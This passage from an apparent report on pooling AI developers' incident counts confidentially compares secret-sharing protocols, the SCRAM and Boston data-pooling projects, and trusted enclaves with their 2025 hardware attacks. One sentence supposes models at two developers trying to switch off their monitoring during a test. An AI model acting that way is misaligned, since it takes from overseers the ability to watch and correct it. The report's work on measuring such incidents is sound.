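Protocols secure against malicious servers can catch this with a hidden tag on every number. The servers hold shares of a secret key, k, that none of them knows, and for each secret x they also hold shares of kx. The tags add up just as the numbers do, so the total of 17 comes with a tag of 17k. A server that raises the total by 5 would have to raise the tag by 5k, which it cannot do without guessing k. With a large prime modulus, the chance of guessing correctly is negligible. Because a cheating server could have corrupted the Beaver triples during preparation, the servers also use up some triples to check others.

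This extra security made Rabbit's comparisons two to three times slower in Wang and colleagues' tests. It covers only the servers' behavior, so proving anything about the inputs requires separate tools.

Refusing to finish is harder to prevent. Suppose servers 1 and 2 announce 63 and 888 first. Server 3 can add its own 66, learn that the total is 17, and then fall silent. Most protocols stop when something goes wrong, and De Viti and colleagues point out that this lets one party block the result repeatedly. Some protocols can at least identify a party that cheated. With an honest majority, a protocol can guarantee that every honest party always receives the result, but cryptographers have proved that this is impossible in general without one. Anonymous participants on the internet could exploit this freely, but six companies and three named operators could sign a contract that penalizes whoever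 stops the calculation.

### Protocols for similar problems

Security researchers have built several systems for organizations that want joint statistics on attacks and weaknesses but will not show one another their records. None of these systems handles AI incidents, but AI developers face much the same problem.

SEPIA, one of the earlier systems, was designed to let network operators combine traffic statistics and security alerts. It separates the organizations that supply data from the servers that process it. In tests, nine servers processed each five-minute batch of data from 140 suppliers in under five minutes. Its designers also ran it on traffic records from 17 networks during the 2007 Skype outage and showed how operators could have used joint statistics to spot and diagnose the problem.

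MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research center, applied MPC more directly to risk. In *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, Hogan, Luther and colleagues consider an organization that lacks the resources to install every security update. Pooled records of past attacks would show which weaknesses attackers use and how much damage they do, but few victims will publish such records. The researchers identified the calculations that would help and built protocols for them with VIFF, an open-source MPC toolkit. The protocols protect each organization even if a limited number of others collude. The one-page summary mentions an evaluation but gives no running times. According to *Privacy-Preserving Collaboration Using Cryptography*, an article on the US government site Digital.gov, the laboratory has also built MPC tools for the Department of Homeland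 Security that compute statistics on vulnerabilities and internet addresses.

The protocol in *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs* (Veugen, Spini and Muller, 2025) comes closest to a confidential incident count. It adds up how often organizations have seen a particular sign of attack, and reveals the total only if at least a preset number of them reported more than zero. Organizations that saw nothing submit a zero, so nobody learns which ones reported a sighting. Each participant holds Shamir shares of everyone's input, and an aggregator passes on encrypted messages that it cannot read.

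The minimum is useful only if participants cannot fake a contribution. Otherwise, an organization with nothing to report could pose as a contributor, push the group past the minimum and see the others' total. Veugen and colleagues prevent this by having everyone submit their number in binary, along with the number of 1s it contains, also in binary. C's 7 is 111, which contains three 1s, so C also submits 11. B submits 000 and 00. To test whether an input is zero, the servers compute 1 − (1 − first digit) × (1 − second digit) on the shorter number, which takes a single multiplication and gives 1 for C and 0 for B. Other checks confirm that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the two numbers agree. Five of the inputs from A to F are nonzero, so a minimum of five would release the total of 17 and a minimum of six would block it.

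On one computer with a laptop processor, the protocol produced about 200 totals a second for three participants and about three a second for 20. Veugen and colleagues estimate that 100 organizations could compute 10,000 totals in about 11 hours. Six developers could total a few dozen figures in seconds, though communication between real sites would add some delay. The protocol detects some forms of cheating but does not fully protect against malicious participants, and a participant can still submit a positive number that is false. An aggregator that controls admission could also add fake participants until it had a majority, though this risk is small when there are six participants and everybody knows who they are.

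The most recent example is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Vulnerability Assessment using Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Cordova Niewold, 2026) uses an MP-SPDZ program to score how exposed a group of organizations is to unpatched software flaws. Each organization enters the severity of its flaws (0 to 100), the number of critical flaws, its average delay in installing fixes (in days), and the exposure of the affected systems (0 to 100). The score is four times the severity plus twice each of the other numbers. For example, an organization with a severity of 80, 5 critical flaws, a 30-day delay and an exposure of 70 scores 530.

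The program reveals the group's average score, the highest score, and how many organizations scored at least 500, and it raises an alert if enough organizations passed 500. It uses Shamir's scheme, and every organization runs its own server.

| Organizations | Time | Data sent by all parties |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 s | 0.13 MB |
| 5 | 0.03 s | 0.85 MB |
| 10 | 0.10 s | 4.5 MB |
| 25 | 1.2 s | 62 MB |
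| 50 | 5.9 s | 475 MB |

A run with 100 organizations failed because the computer could not start enough processes. The steep rise supports De Viti and colleagues' advice to keep the group of servers small, but for six developers the overhead would be trivial. Cordova Niewold used invented data, ran everything on one machine with no network delay, and assumed honest-but-curious participants. He first tried MASCOT, which protects against malicious parties, but it would not compile on his system. He timed only the whole program, so the results do not show how long the average took compared with the maximum and the threshold count.

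The published results can reveal more than the calculation does. In the run with three organizations, the average was 480 and the maximum was 644. The organization that scored 644 could work out that the other two scores added up to 796.

### Who would run the servers

AI developers could each run one of the servers. With six servers and additive sharing, each developer's count would stay secret unless the other five all colluded, and those five could work it out anyway by subtracting their own counts from the published total. But any one developer could stop the calculation by going offline. Under the setting that Veugen and colleagues use, any three of six developers could together reconstruct the other three's incident counts.

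Using three outside operators would be simpler, and they should be organizations with little reason to collude. They could be a government office, the Frontier Model Forum and a university. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, could hold a share of every developer's near-miss count without being able to read any of the counts. The Forum represents the developers, so it would have little reason to help a regulator expose them. The university would have a reputation to protect and no stake in the total.

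If two of the three operators collude under Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two shares, they can combine their shares and read all six counts. The protocol would not reveal this, and protection against malicious servers would not prevent it, because they would do it privately after following every step correctly. If they kept their earlier shares, they could also read the counts from every earlier quarter. Veugen and colleagues criticize an earlier design with two aggregators because two colluding aggregators amount to a single trusted third party.

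A court order that bound both operators could have the same effect as collusion, which is an argument for putting them in different countries. An intruder could also obtain both operators' shares if they rented space from one cloud provider or relied on the same technician. Wagh and colleagues suggest public reputation scores for operators, proof that they ran the protocol correctly, and regular rotation. Proof of correct operation would not expose two operators who combined their shares later. Rotation would limit how many quarters any pair could reveal, but over time more operators would hold shares.

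Additive sharing among the three operators would be safer, because two of them could collude and still learn nothing. If one honest operator deletes its shares each quarter, the other two operators' shares become useless, whereas the two-share scheme needs two operators to delete theirs. However, additive sharing also lets any one operator block the total. A crashed server causes only a short delay, since the developers can submit again the next day. A deliberate refusal is more serious, because an operator sympathetic to the industry could withhold its subtotal in a bad quarter. The developers would probably prefer additive sharing, since a leaked count cannot be taken back. A regulator might prefer the two-share scheme, because no single operator could then suppress the total.

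## Results from firms that pooled cyber-loss and pay data under encryption

Companies have already pooled figures about as sensitive as AI incident counts. The closest cases come from cybersecurity, where secrecy also leaves gaps in the data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a 2020 review that found little data on how often rare, costly attacks happen or how much they cost, and notes that many organizations do not disclose breaches. Researchers at MIT built a platform to collect such data confidentially and tested it with six firms and later with 25. A longer-running project in Boston has pooled pay data from more than 100 employers.

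### A proposal for banks

An early proposal for measuring an industry's risk this way came from finance. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, regulators could not see how heavily the insurer AIG had bet on credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, blamed trade secrecy. Financial firms can rarely patent their methods, so they hide them, along with much of the data that would reveal their risks. The researchers proposed that firms use secret sharing to compute industry-wide figures, such as the total leverage of all hedge funds.

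The paper's protocol for sums needs no outside servers. Each pair of banks privately exchanges random numbers. Each bank then adds the random numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the ones it sent, and announces the result. In the paper's example, three banks hold 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and do all arithmetic modulo 3. They announce 1, 1.1 and 1.5, which add up to 3.6, or 0.6 modulo 3. Each random number cancels because one bank adds it and another subtracts it. As with other additive sharing, a bank that drops out midway makes the sum unusable.

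Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The Federal Reserve had already published these figures, so the exercise tested the arithmetic but not whether banks would take part. The researchers expected the industry to adopt such measures voluntarily and quickly. More than a decade later, *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, listed practical uses of cryptographic computing. The list included a system for matching banks' inventories but no industry-wide risk index.

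### The SCRAM pilot

Lo later helped build SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), the MIT platform that computes on encrypted inputs. *SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot in which six large companies pooled their adoption rates for 171 security measures and their losses from 49 incidents. The measures came from a standard checklist published by the Center for Internet Security. MIT News instead gives seven companies and 50 incidents, and says the companies averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue.

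The pilot had three steps:

1. The researchers and the companies' staff designed the questions together. Each company then gathered its own answers: which measures it had adopted, how much money it had lost to attacks over two years, and which defenses had failed.
2. SCRAM's software encrypted each company's answers and sent them to a central server, which added them up without being able to read them.
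3. The server returned the encrypted totals, and each company used its own secret key to help unlock them.

Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* quotes the researchers as saying that decrypting any of the data requires every participant's key. Even five companies working together could not decrypt the sixth's answers. As with additive sharing, any one company could block the result by refusing to use its key.

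Together, the companies had lost more than $1 million to each of three failures: not stopping malware, not keeping attackers from communicating through unauthorized ports (network entry points that should be closed), and not managing the logs that record activity on their systems. The port losses were surprising because every company had said that it blocked unauthorized ports. A company can truthfully report that it has a safeguard even if the safeguard works badly, so a pooled figure for how many AI developers monitor their models would not show how well the monitoring works.

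The researchers described the pilot as a proof of concept. Reynolds told MIT News that with 70 or 80 companies, the team could put a dollar figure on the risk of a particular defense failing. A larger group would also make it less likely that the totals would reveal the size of a single incident.

### Twenty-five firms and 161 numbers

For the follow-up, Reynolds and colleagues recruited 25 firms from one information sharing and analysis organization, a body through which companies exchange security warnings. They do not name the organization because the results are sensitive. The 25 firms had a combined annual revenue of $23 billion, slightly less than that of the average company in the pilot.

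Each firm rated its use of 22 security controls, such as multifactor authentication and offline backups, on a four-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". The controls came from a White House executive order and a White House memo on ransomware. Each firm also reported its incidents from January 2021 to June 2023 that cost more than $5,000. For each incident, it gave the loss and named up to five controls whose failure it blamed.

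The computation released 161 numbers:

| What the computation released | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Average rating for each control | 22 |
| How many firms gave each control each of the four ratings | 88 |
| Total number of incidents | 1 |
| How often each control failed | 22 |
| Total losses | 1 |
| Losses attributed to each control | 22 |
| Number of incidents in each of five ranges of loss | 5 |
| **Total** | **161** |

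All of these results come from simple sums, but releasing this much detail about 25 firms carries risks. Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* later showed that SCRAM's totals can reveal sensitive information about individual participants.

Three firms reported four incidents that cost $580,000 in total. The firms blamed $325,000 of this on failing to evaluate employees' security skills, $90,000 on poor training, $75,000 each on failing to test backups and failing to store them offline, and $15,000 on missing multifactor authentication. SCRAM split each loss equally among the controls that the firm blamed, so these figures partly reflect the firms' opinions about what went wrong.

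The participants had expected much larger losses. Several suspected selection bias, since a firm that joins a security organization and volunteers for such a study probably protects itself better than most. Reynolds and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the leading firms in the industry. A voluntary pool of AI developers could be skewed in the same way if the least careful ones stayed out.

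### From totals to a forecast

Reynolds and colleagues used the totals to estimate each firm's yearly risk, R, as P × L × G. P is the average number of incidents per firm per year, which is 0.064 (four incidents among 25 firms in two and a half years). L is the average loss per incident, $145,000. Multiplying P by L gives $9,280, the loss an average firm should expect in a year. The researchers call this the "fair price" of insurance, before the insurer's own costs and profit.

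G, the "defense gap index", adjusts this average for how well a particular firm protects itself. The researchers first gave each control a weight. The five controls that firms had blamed for losses received 75% of the weight, in proportion to the losses, so evaluating employees' skills alone counted for 42%. The other 17 controls shared the remaining 25%. Each firm then compares its own ratings with the group's averages and uses the weights to work out how far above or below average it is overall. The last step turns that percentage, x, into a multiplier:

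G = e^(−4.796x)

For an average firm, x is 0 and G is 1. A firm 35% below average has a G of about 5.4 and a forecast loss of $49,723 a year. A firm 35% above average has a forecast loss of $1,732 a year.

Each firm does this calculation privately by entering its own ratings in a spreadsheet that already contains the group's results, so nobody else learns its forecast. AI developers could compare themselves with their peers in the same way if the group's averages were safe to release.

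To draw the curve for G, the researchers needed individual losses, but they knew only the total, $580,000, and the range each loss fell in. Two firms had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and a third had lost between $5,000 and $50,000. To estimate the largest loss, the researchers subtracted from the total $50,000 for the third firm, the most it could have lost, and $50,000 for the second, the least it could have lost. They lowered the resulting $480,000 to $450,000 to allow for uncertainty. Based on the total and the ranges alone, the largest loss could have been anything from $265,000 to $500,000.

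The researchers also had to guess how well protected these firms were. They assigned the $450,000 loss to a firm 30% below average and a $50,000 loss to a firm 15% above average. They could not check either guess against the totals, which did not link any firm's losses to its ratings. The model therefore assumes that better security means smaller losses. Even then the curve fits poorly. It gives a loss of about $611,000 at 30% below average, where they had placed the $450,000 loss.

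Reynolds and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes "a bit of art mixed with science" and argue that a little real data is better than none. That argument works well for P and L, which follow directly from the totals, but less well for G. Even for P and L, four incidents are a thin basis for any average. One of the paper's key findings is that firms with the worst security gain the most from improving it. The researchers say other studies support this, but in their own model it follows from the curve shape they chose.

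The model could still gain legal weight. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) proposed protecting firms from liability if they had set aside enough money to cover the losses that such a model forecasts for them. Weitzner, a co-author of the 25-firm study, illustrated the idea with data from municipalities, where the average forecast was $2,523 a year. Under such a rule, errors in the curve would affect who wins a lawsuit.

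The researchers could not see individual records, so they could not look through the raw entries for errors such as an extra zero. They could only build in a check that ran before each firm uploaded its data. One firm's two incidents also appeared as a single amount, which made the ranges harder to interpret.

Secure computation can avoid some of these limitations. Reynolds and colleagues would have preferred to set the weights by measuring how closely each control's ratings tracked losses across firms, but the tools for that were still in development. MPC can calculate such correlations by multiplying hidden numbers. The harder problem is that researchers must choose every calculation before they know what is interesting in the data.

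### Pay data in Boston

The Boston project has involved more firms and lasted longer. In 2013 the city set out to measure its gender and racial pay gaps, and local employers promised to contribute payroll data. According to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), the work stalled because employers feared lawsuits over what the data might show, as did the outside organizations that the city asked to hold it. Researchers at Boston University got the work moving again by offering a method in which nobody would hold the data.

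The method is additive sharing with two shares. Each employer disguises its pay totals with huge random numbers, then sends the disguised totals to Boston University and the random numbers to a separate organization. That organization gives the university only the sum of all the employers' random numbers. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains that the university can then calculate the combined pay gap without learning any company's totals. The two organizations could read everything if they colluded, but Himmelsbach and colleagues argue that both depend on their reputations and would become legally liable.

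The team finished a pilot in June 2015. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* reports that later rounds covered 69 companies with 112,600 employees in 2016 and 134 companies with 156,000 employees in 2021. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, reports that the 2017 round covered 114 companies and 166,705 employees, about 16% of Greater Boston's workforce. That round found a larger gender pay gap than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated.

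Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gender wage gap in the pooled data fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Because the method hides individual employers, readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from better pay for women rather than from employers joining or leaving the pool. A quarterly total of AI incidents would be just as ambiguous if a developer joined or left.

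The same team ran a much smaller pool in March 2018, when nine companies totaled their dealings with local minority-owned businesses. One company entered a number larger than the software's maximum of about 4.3 billion, which caused an error. Because the researchers could not look at the entry and correct it, they used MPC during the session to rebuild everyone's shares with a larger modulus of 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. In doing so they learned that one company's figure was above 4.3 billion, although anyone could have inferred this from its public earnings reports. Lapets and colleagues warn that recovering from a mistaken submission is often impossible.

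### What persuaded firms to take part

Secrecy was essential in Boston, but employers also had to be persuaded and trained, which took more effort than the computing. Himmelsbach and colleagues attribute the two years between the project's start and its first use to the time spent reassuring employers and the need for a tool that nontechnical staff could use. The team chose a simple protocol that it could explain to business leaders, built it to run in a web browser and held training sessions. Each collection stayed open for about two weeks so that employers could submit when it suited them and correct mistakes.

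Firms may also have taken part for the information they got in return. Boston's employers can privately see how they rank against the rest of the group, and the 25 firms in the SCRAM study received their own risk forecasts. In Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023), the council's director, Borman, says employers contribute because the university's software keeps their data secure. Neither explanation comes from the employers themselves, so it is hard to say whether the information or the security mattered more.

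Several of the companies that MIT approached for its pilot were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing. According to Boston University, 110 employers had signed up with the Boston council by March 2016, but the council's report for that year included data from only 69. MIT found its 25 firms through an organization they already belonged to, and the Frontier Model Forum could recruit AI developers in the same way.

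### How AI developers differ

A pool of the six developers, A to F, would be as small as SCRAM's pilot, and the industry has too few developers to reach the 70 or 80 companies that Reynolds wanted. The pool could gather more data only by running for many quarters. Its small size would also make each member's data harder to protect. In *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence (2022) looked for an alternative to differential privacy for SCRAM because SCRAM had few contributors and its users could not tolerate much noise.

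AI developers are also less alike. The SCRAM model uses the same P and L for every firm because it assumes that similar firms face similar threats. That is plausible for 25 members of one industry group, but much less so for a developer that serves hundreds of millions of people and another that mostly sells to a few businesses. If C's 7 incidents came from a hundred times as much use as F's 2, C would have a much better record, and an average of about three incidents per developer would describe neither firm. The developers could also enter their total usage to let the protocol calculate incidents per million users, but each would then have another secret number to protect.

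The biggest practical difference is that the earlier projects could use existing categories, while AI developers have no common list of safeguards and each has its own safety framework. SCRAM's researchers took their lists of controls from the Center for Internet Security and the White House, and the Boston team modeled its pay form on one the federal government already used. Cyber incidents are also easier to add up, since the losses from a stolen database and a ransomware attack can both be measured in money. An AI model that tries to disable its monitoring may cause no financial loss, so developers would need to agree on a severity scale before they could combine anything more than counts.

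AI developers would find it easier in other respects, because their engineers could inspect the protocol's code and run their own servers and would not need a browser tool designed for payroll departments. Their lawyers would still need convincing, as Boston's employers did.

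## Computing a pooled figure inside a trusted enclave

MPC keeps C's count of 7 secret by never assembling it in one place. A trusted enclave instead gathers all six counts in one computer and relies on the chip to keep everyone out, including the company that owns the computer.

### One total from one machine

Suppose the six developers rent a server from a cloud company and agree on a short program that adds six numbers. They would get their quarterly total in eight steps:

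1. Each developer builds the program from the agreed source code and calculates its measurement, a 384-bit fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The cloud company starts the program in an enclave, and the chip measures whatever it is loading.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the program, but decrypting it takes the private key, which stays inside the enclave.
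4. The program asks the chip for an attestation, a signed report that contains the chip's measurement and a fingerprint of the public key.
5. Each developer checks the signature and compares the chip's measurement with its own. If they differ, the cloud company has loaded some other program, and the developer sends nothing.
6. Each developer signs its count, encrypts it with the public key and sends it.
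7. The program decrypts the six counts, adds them and publishes 17, along with a second attestation that contains a fingerprint of the result. Anyone can then check that the 17 came from the agreed program.
8. The program erases the counts and its private key, and the enclave shuts down.

Without the fingerprint of the public key in step 4, the cloud company could pass on a genuine attestation with its own key and read every count. A developer can also send a random number for the chip to include in the report, which shows that the report is new.

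*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how an AMD chip measures a program. The chip hashes the first block of memory together with the block's address, then hashes each later block together with the previous result. Changing one byte or the loading order changes the final value, so the developers' builds have to match byte for byte. Even a different timestamp inside a file would make them differ. The chip measures only what it loads at the start, so the developers have to put the whole program in the initial image or have the program check any file it opens later.

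The program also has to contain the six developers' public keys and refuse to publish anything until it has a signed count from each of them. Without those checks, the cloud company could pose as A, B, D, E and F, enter five zeros and read C's 7 as the total. Starting a second copy of the program would not help the company, because that copy would have a new private key and could not decrypt counts meant for the first.

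A human aggregator can only promise to delete the counts, whereas an enclave deletes them using code that the developers approve before they send anything. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a similar sequence in OpenMined's 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which also ended by shutting down the enclave and removing what remained in it.

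The cloud company can still switch off the machine, and AMD's design is not meant to prevent this. But if the program encrypts the total before sending it to the developers, the company cannot see a bad figure and then decide to suppress it.

### The parts and the products

An enclave keeps data readable only inside the processor. Circuits on the chip encrypt data when it goes to main memory and decrypt it when it returns. AMD's chips create a new encryption key for each enclave. The hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run many customers' programs on one machine, never has that key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The hardware also detects if the hypervisor tries to alter or swap the enclave's memory.

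The chip signs the attestation with a second kind of key. It derives this key from secrets that AMD fuses into each processor during manufacturing and from the version of its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. AMD publishes a certificate for each chip's key, which leads back through an intermediate key to a root key that AMD keeps offline in secure hardware. A developer that already has AMD's root certificate can check the whole chain itself. It should also check that AMD has not revoked the certificate, that the firmware is recent enough and that the enclave is not in debugging mode, which lets outsiders look inside.

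Many customers leave these checks to an attestation service. In their trial, Trask and colleagues used services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft. They noted that anyone could run such a service, but its users would have to trust the operator.

Three products cover most server use in 2026:

| Product | What it protects | Whose signature a developer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine on an Intel server processor | Intel's |
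| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine on an AMD server processor | AMD's |
| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | A GPU's memory, its link to the processor and its links to other GPUs | NVIDIA's and the processor maker's |

A virtual machine is a software copy of a whole computer, including its operating system. Protecting the whole machine makes it easy to move existing software into an enclave, but it puts far more code inside. Intel's older SGX protects only selected parts of a program, which would suit a six-number sum. The GPU product works with a processor enclave, so a developer has to check two attestations.

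*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 IDC survey of more than 600 IT leaders, which found that 18% of organizations were using enclave technology in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

### When an enclave is worth using

Simple sums, yes/no counts and histograms do not need an enclave. Three servers can add six secret-shared counts almost instantly, and nobody has to trust a chip.

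An enclave is more useful when the developers cannot agree on what to count. Suppose a model at A and a model at B both try to switch off their monitoring during a test. A's staff call this a serious incident, but B's staff call it a failed test, so B reports zero. The developers could send their raw logs to an enclave, where one AI classifier reads every entry and applies the same definition to all six firms. The total would then count the same kind of event at every firm, at least for events that each firm had logged. The developers would need to agree on the classifier as well as the program. Model files are usually too large to load at the start, so the program would check the classifier file's fingerprint before using it.

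Forough and colleagues say MPC and homomorphic encryption slow computation by two to four orders of magnitude, which they consider impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters. A classification job that takes an hour on ordinary machines would take between four days and fourteen months. A quarterly statistic need not be interactive, so a small classifier at the fast end of that range might be tolerable, but a large language model reading six firms' logs probably would not be.

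The slowdown in an enclave is far smaller, though it varies with the software and the job. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the enclave software company Confidential.ai, ran the same language models on the same machine with and without protection, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an older GPU on Google Cloud for Mozilla's Anonym unit.

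| Setup | Drop in text produced per second |
|---|---|
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200, modified software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Eight B200s, answers of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| One H100 on Google Cloud | 15–17% |

Wang and colleagues report 18% and 21% for the H100 because they divide by the slower speed, whereas the table divides by the faster one, as Asad and Grunseid do. Wang and colleagues advise setting aside 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

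Asad and Grunseid traced almost all of the loss to communication, since calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. Standard software makes the GPU wait while each new piece of text travels back to the processor under encryption, but changes to the software remove most of that wait. With several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them also takes time, mostly while the model reads its input. This particularly affects a classifier, which reads a long log and writes a short label. In one test that split a model across GPUs and limited answers to 256 tokens, the loss grew from 9% with inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with inputs of about 32,000. The developers could avoid most of this added loss by choosing a classifier that fits on a single GPU.

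Even in the worst case in the table, a one-hour job would take about an hour and 40 minutes. The bigger drawback is that raw logs are much more sensitive than counts. If the enclave fails while adding six numbers, a rival may learn C's count of 7, but if it fails while classifying logs, the rival may learn what C's models did and how C caught them.

### Everyone a developer must trust

Asad and colleagues point out that enclaves replace trust in many parties with concentrated trust in a few. For the six developers, the few would be these:

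- **The chip maker.** AMD or Intel must have built no back door, kept its root key safe and written firmware without exploitable flaws. Classifying logs on a GPU adds NVIDIA.
- **The attestation service**, if a developer does not check the attestations itself. A dishonest service could approve the wrong program.
- **Whoever has physical access to the machine.** Chip makers do not promise to withstand someone who can open the server while it is running.
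- **The authors of the code.** This includes the adding program or classifier, the operating system and everything else in the enclave. An attestation identifies a program, and a program with a back door has a perfectly valid measurement. Each developer has to review the code or trust someone who has.

Participants must trust the cloud company to secure its building, but not to run the software, because its administrators can control the hypervisor without being able to read the counts. This split is awkward because the same company employs both the administrators and the people with physical access to the machines. AI developers have a further problem because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest clouds, also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The obvious hosts for a pool of AI incident data therefore include some of the firms whose data would be in it.

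Cloud companies may also supply some of the code. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum research forum by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, compares the main providers ("TEE", short for trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave). Google signs the startup firmware for its enclaves but has not published the source code, so customers can confirm which firmware is running but cannot easily find out what it does. On Microsoft's Azure, Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software instead of the customer's own system, so customers have to check their system another way. The post concludes that, in practice, customers of all three large providers still trust the operator.

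A government could also order these companies to help. The author argues that a state with legal power over both the cloud company and the chip maker could defeat the whole arrangement, but acknowledges that it is speculative to suggest chip makers keep keys they could hand over. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks that enclaves are a poor defense against one's own host and that their real value is making forced disclosure too expensive. On that view, an enclave would still help the six developers, because a cloud company that received a subpoena for C's count would have no readable copy to hand over. But Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and a Chinese developer might refuse to rely on them.

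### What the 2025 attacks showed

In late 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server enclaves, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only on machines with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail worked on the latest Intel and AMD products. It also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's enclave.

The most serious result concerned attestation keys. According to the Ethereum forum post, anyone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could extract Intel signing keys and use them to forge attestations. WireTap used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network, which then sent back its secret seed. TEE.fail produced an attestation for Intel TDX with a nonsense measurement, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail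 also extracted private keys from widely used encryption software on AMD's chips, even with AMD's newest protection against such leaks turned on, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the TEE.fail attack outside research.

One stolen key would undermine step 5 for the six developers. Someone who had extracted a key from any suitable Intel server, perhaps one bought secondhand, could send C an attestation with the measurement it expected. C would approve the attestation and send its encrypted 7 to an ordinary computer. The attacker would not need to enter the data center the developers had chosen.

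Both chip makers replied that their products do not promise to prevent such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to an earlier statement that such physical attacks were out of scope. A technical paper from Intel (2026) rates the protection of secrets against physical attacks as "partial" and lists no protection against an attacker who puts old data back into memory. These replies are consistent with the companies' earlier statements, and few buyers of cloud services expect an attack from someone inside the data center. But attestation is supposed to let customers trust a machine they cannot see, and after 2025 a valid signature no longer shows that the machine is in a safe place.

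A real repair would require new hardware. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that the flaw is in how the chips encrypt memory and that waiting for a robust fix is not realistic as of 2026. Intel's earlier enclaves for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued them, partly for performance reasons.

The main change since then has been a way to show who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by Intel employees, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The six developers could require a machine that their chosen cloud company had endorsed. A forged attestation would then fail, because a stolen key is tied to the chip it came from, and that chip would not be on the company's list. AMD already issues signing keys to cloud providers,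 with a similar effect. Sakurai's design lets any organization endorse machines from Intel, AMD or Arm, and checking an endorsement takes about five milliseconds.

These statements show who owns a machine but not how well the owner guards it. They don't protect against a dishonest employee, for instance. They can also go out of date, because Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default and a cloud company may sell a server before then. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

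Asad and colleagues report that in 2026, researchers used only software, without physical access, to extract the secret behind the attestation keys on an older generation of AMD server chips. This let them forge attestations for any firmware version. AMD patched the first in the chain of flaws they exploited, but a patch cannot make a chip trustworthy again once its secret has leaked. The developers should therefore exclude that generation.

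### Enclaves compared with MPC

The comparison below assumes three MPC operators, using either additive sharing or the two-share version of Shamir's scheme.

| | MPC | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Who could expose C's count | All three operators, or any two in the two-share version | The chip maker, the code's authors or someone with physical access, each acting alone |
| Time for a one-hour classification job | About four days to fourteen months | Up to an hour and 40 minutes |
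| Who could block the total | Any one operator, or any two in the two-share version | The cloud company |
| Past counts after a breach | At risk if the operators kept their shares | Safe if the enclave erased its keys |

MPC is stronger on trust because its secrecy has no single point of failure. If the developers ran the servers themselves under additive sharing, C could keep its count secret by guarding its own server. Developers using an enclave cannot take over the role of Intel or AMD in the same way. However, the chip makers have no obvious interest in C's incident count and would risk a large business by deliberately betraying customers, whereas MPC operators such as a government office and an industry body care a great deal about the figures.

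Enclaves and MPC also fail differently. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how to recover after Intel fixes a flaw in the enclave's software or firmware. Everyone installs the update, and customers can then use attestation to tell which machines have it. The 2025 weaknesses are in the hardware and will last as long as the machines do. MPC operators can replace a compromised server with any other computer, and one stolen set of shares is useless on its own.

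The enclave protects past data better than MPC, whose operators could still read it if they had kept enough of their shares. An attestation key stolen in 2027 would not decrypt the counts that developers sent in 2026, because each quarter the program erased the private keys needed to decrypt them. Developers would need to worry only about quarters in which someone was attacking the machine.

Running the same program on several enclaves makes a wrong total easier to detect but makes the inputs more vulnerable to a breach, as the forum post points out. If two cloud companies each compute the total and one announces 12 instead of 17, everyone can see that something is wrong. But C's count would then be in two places, and a breach at either would expose it.

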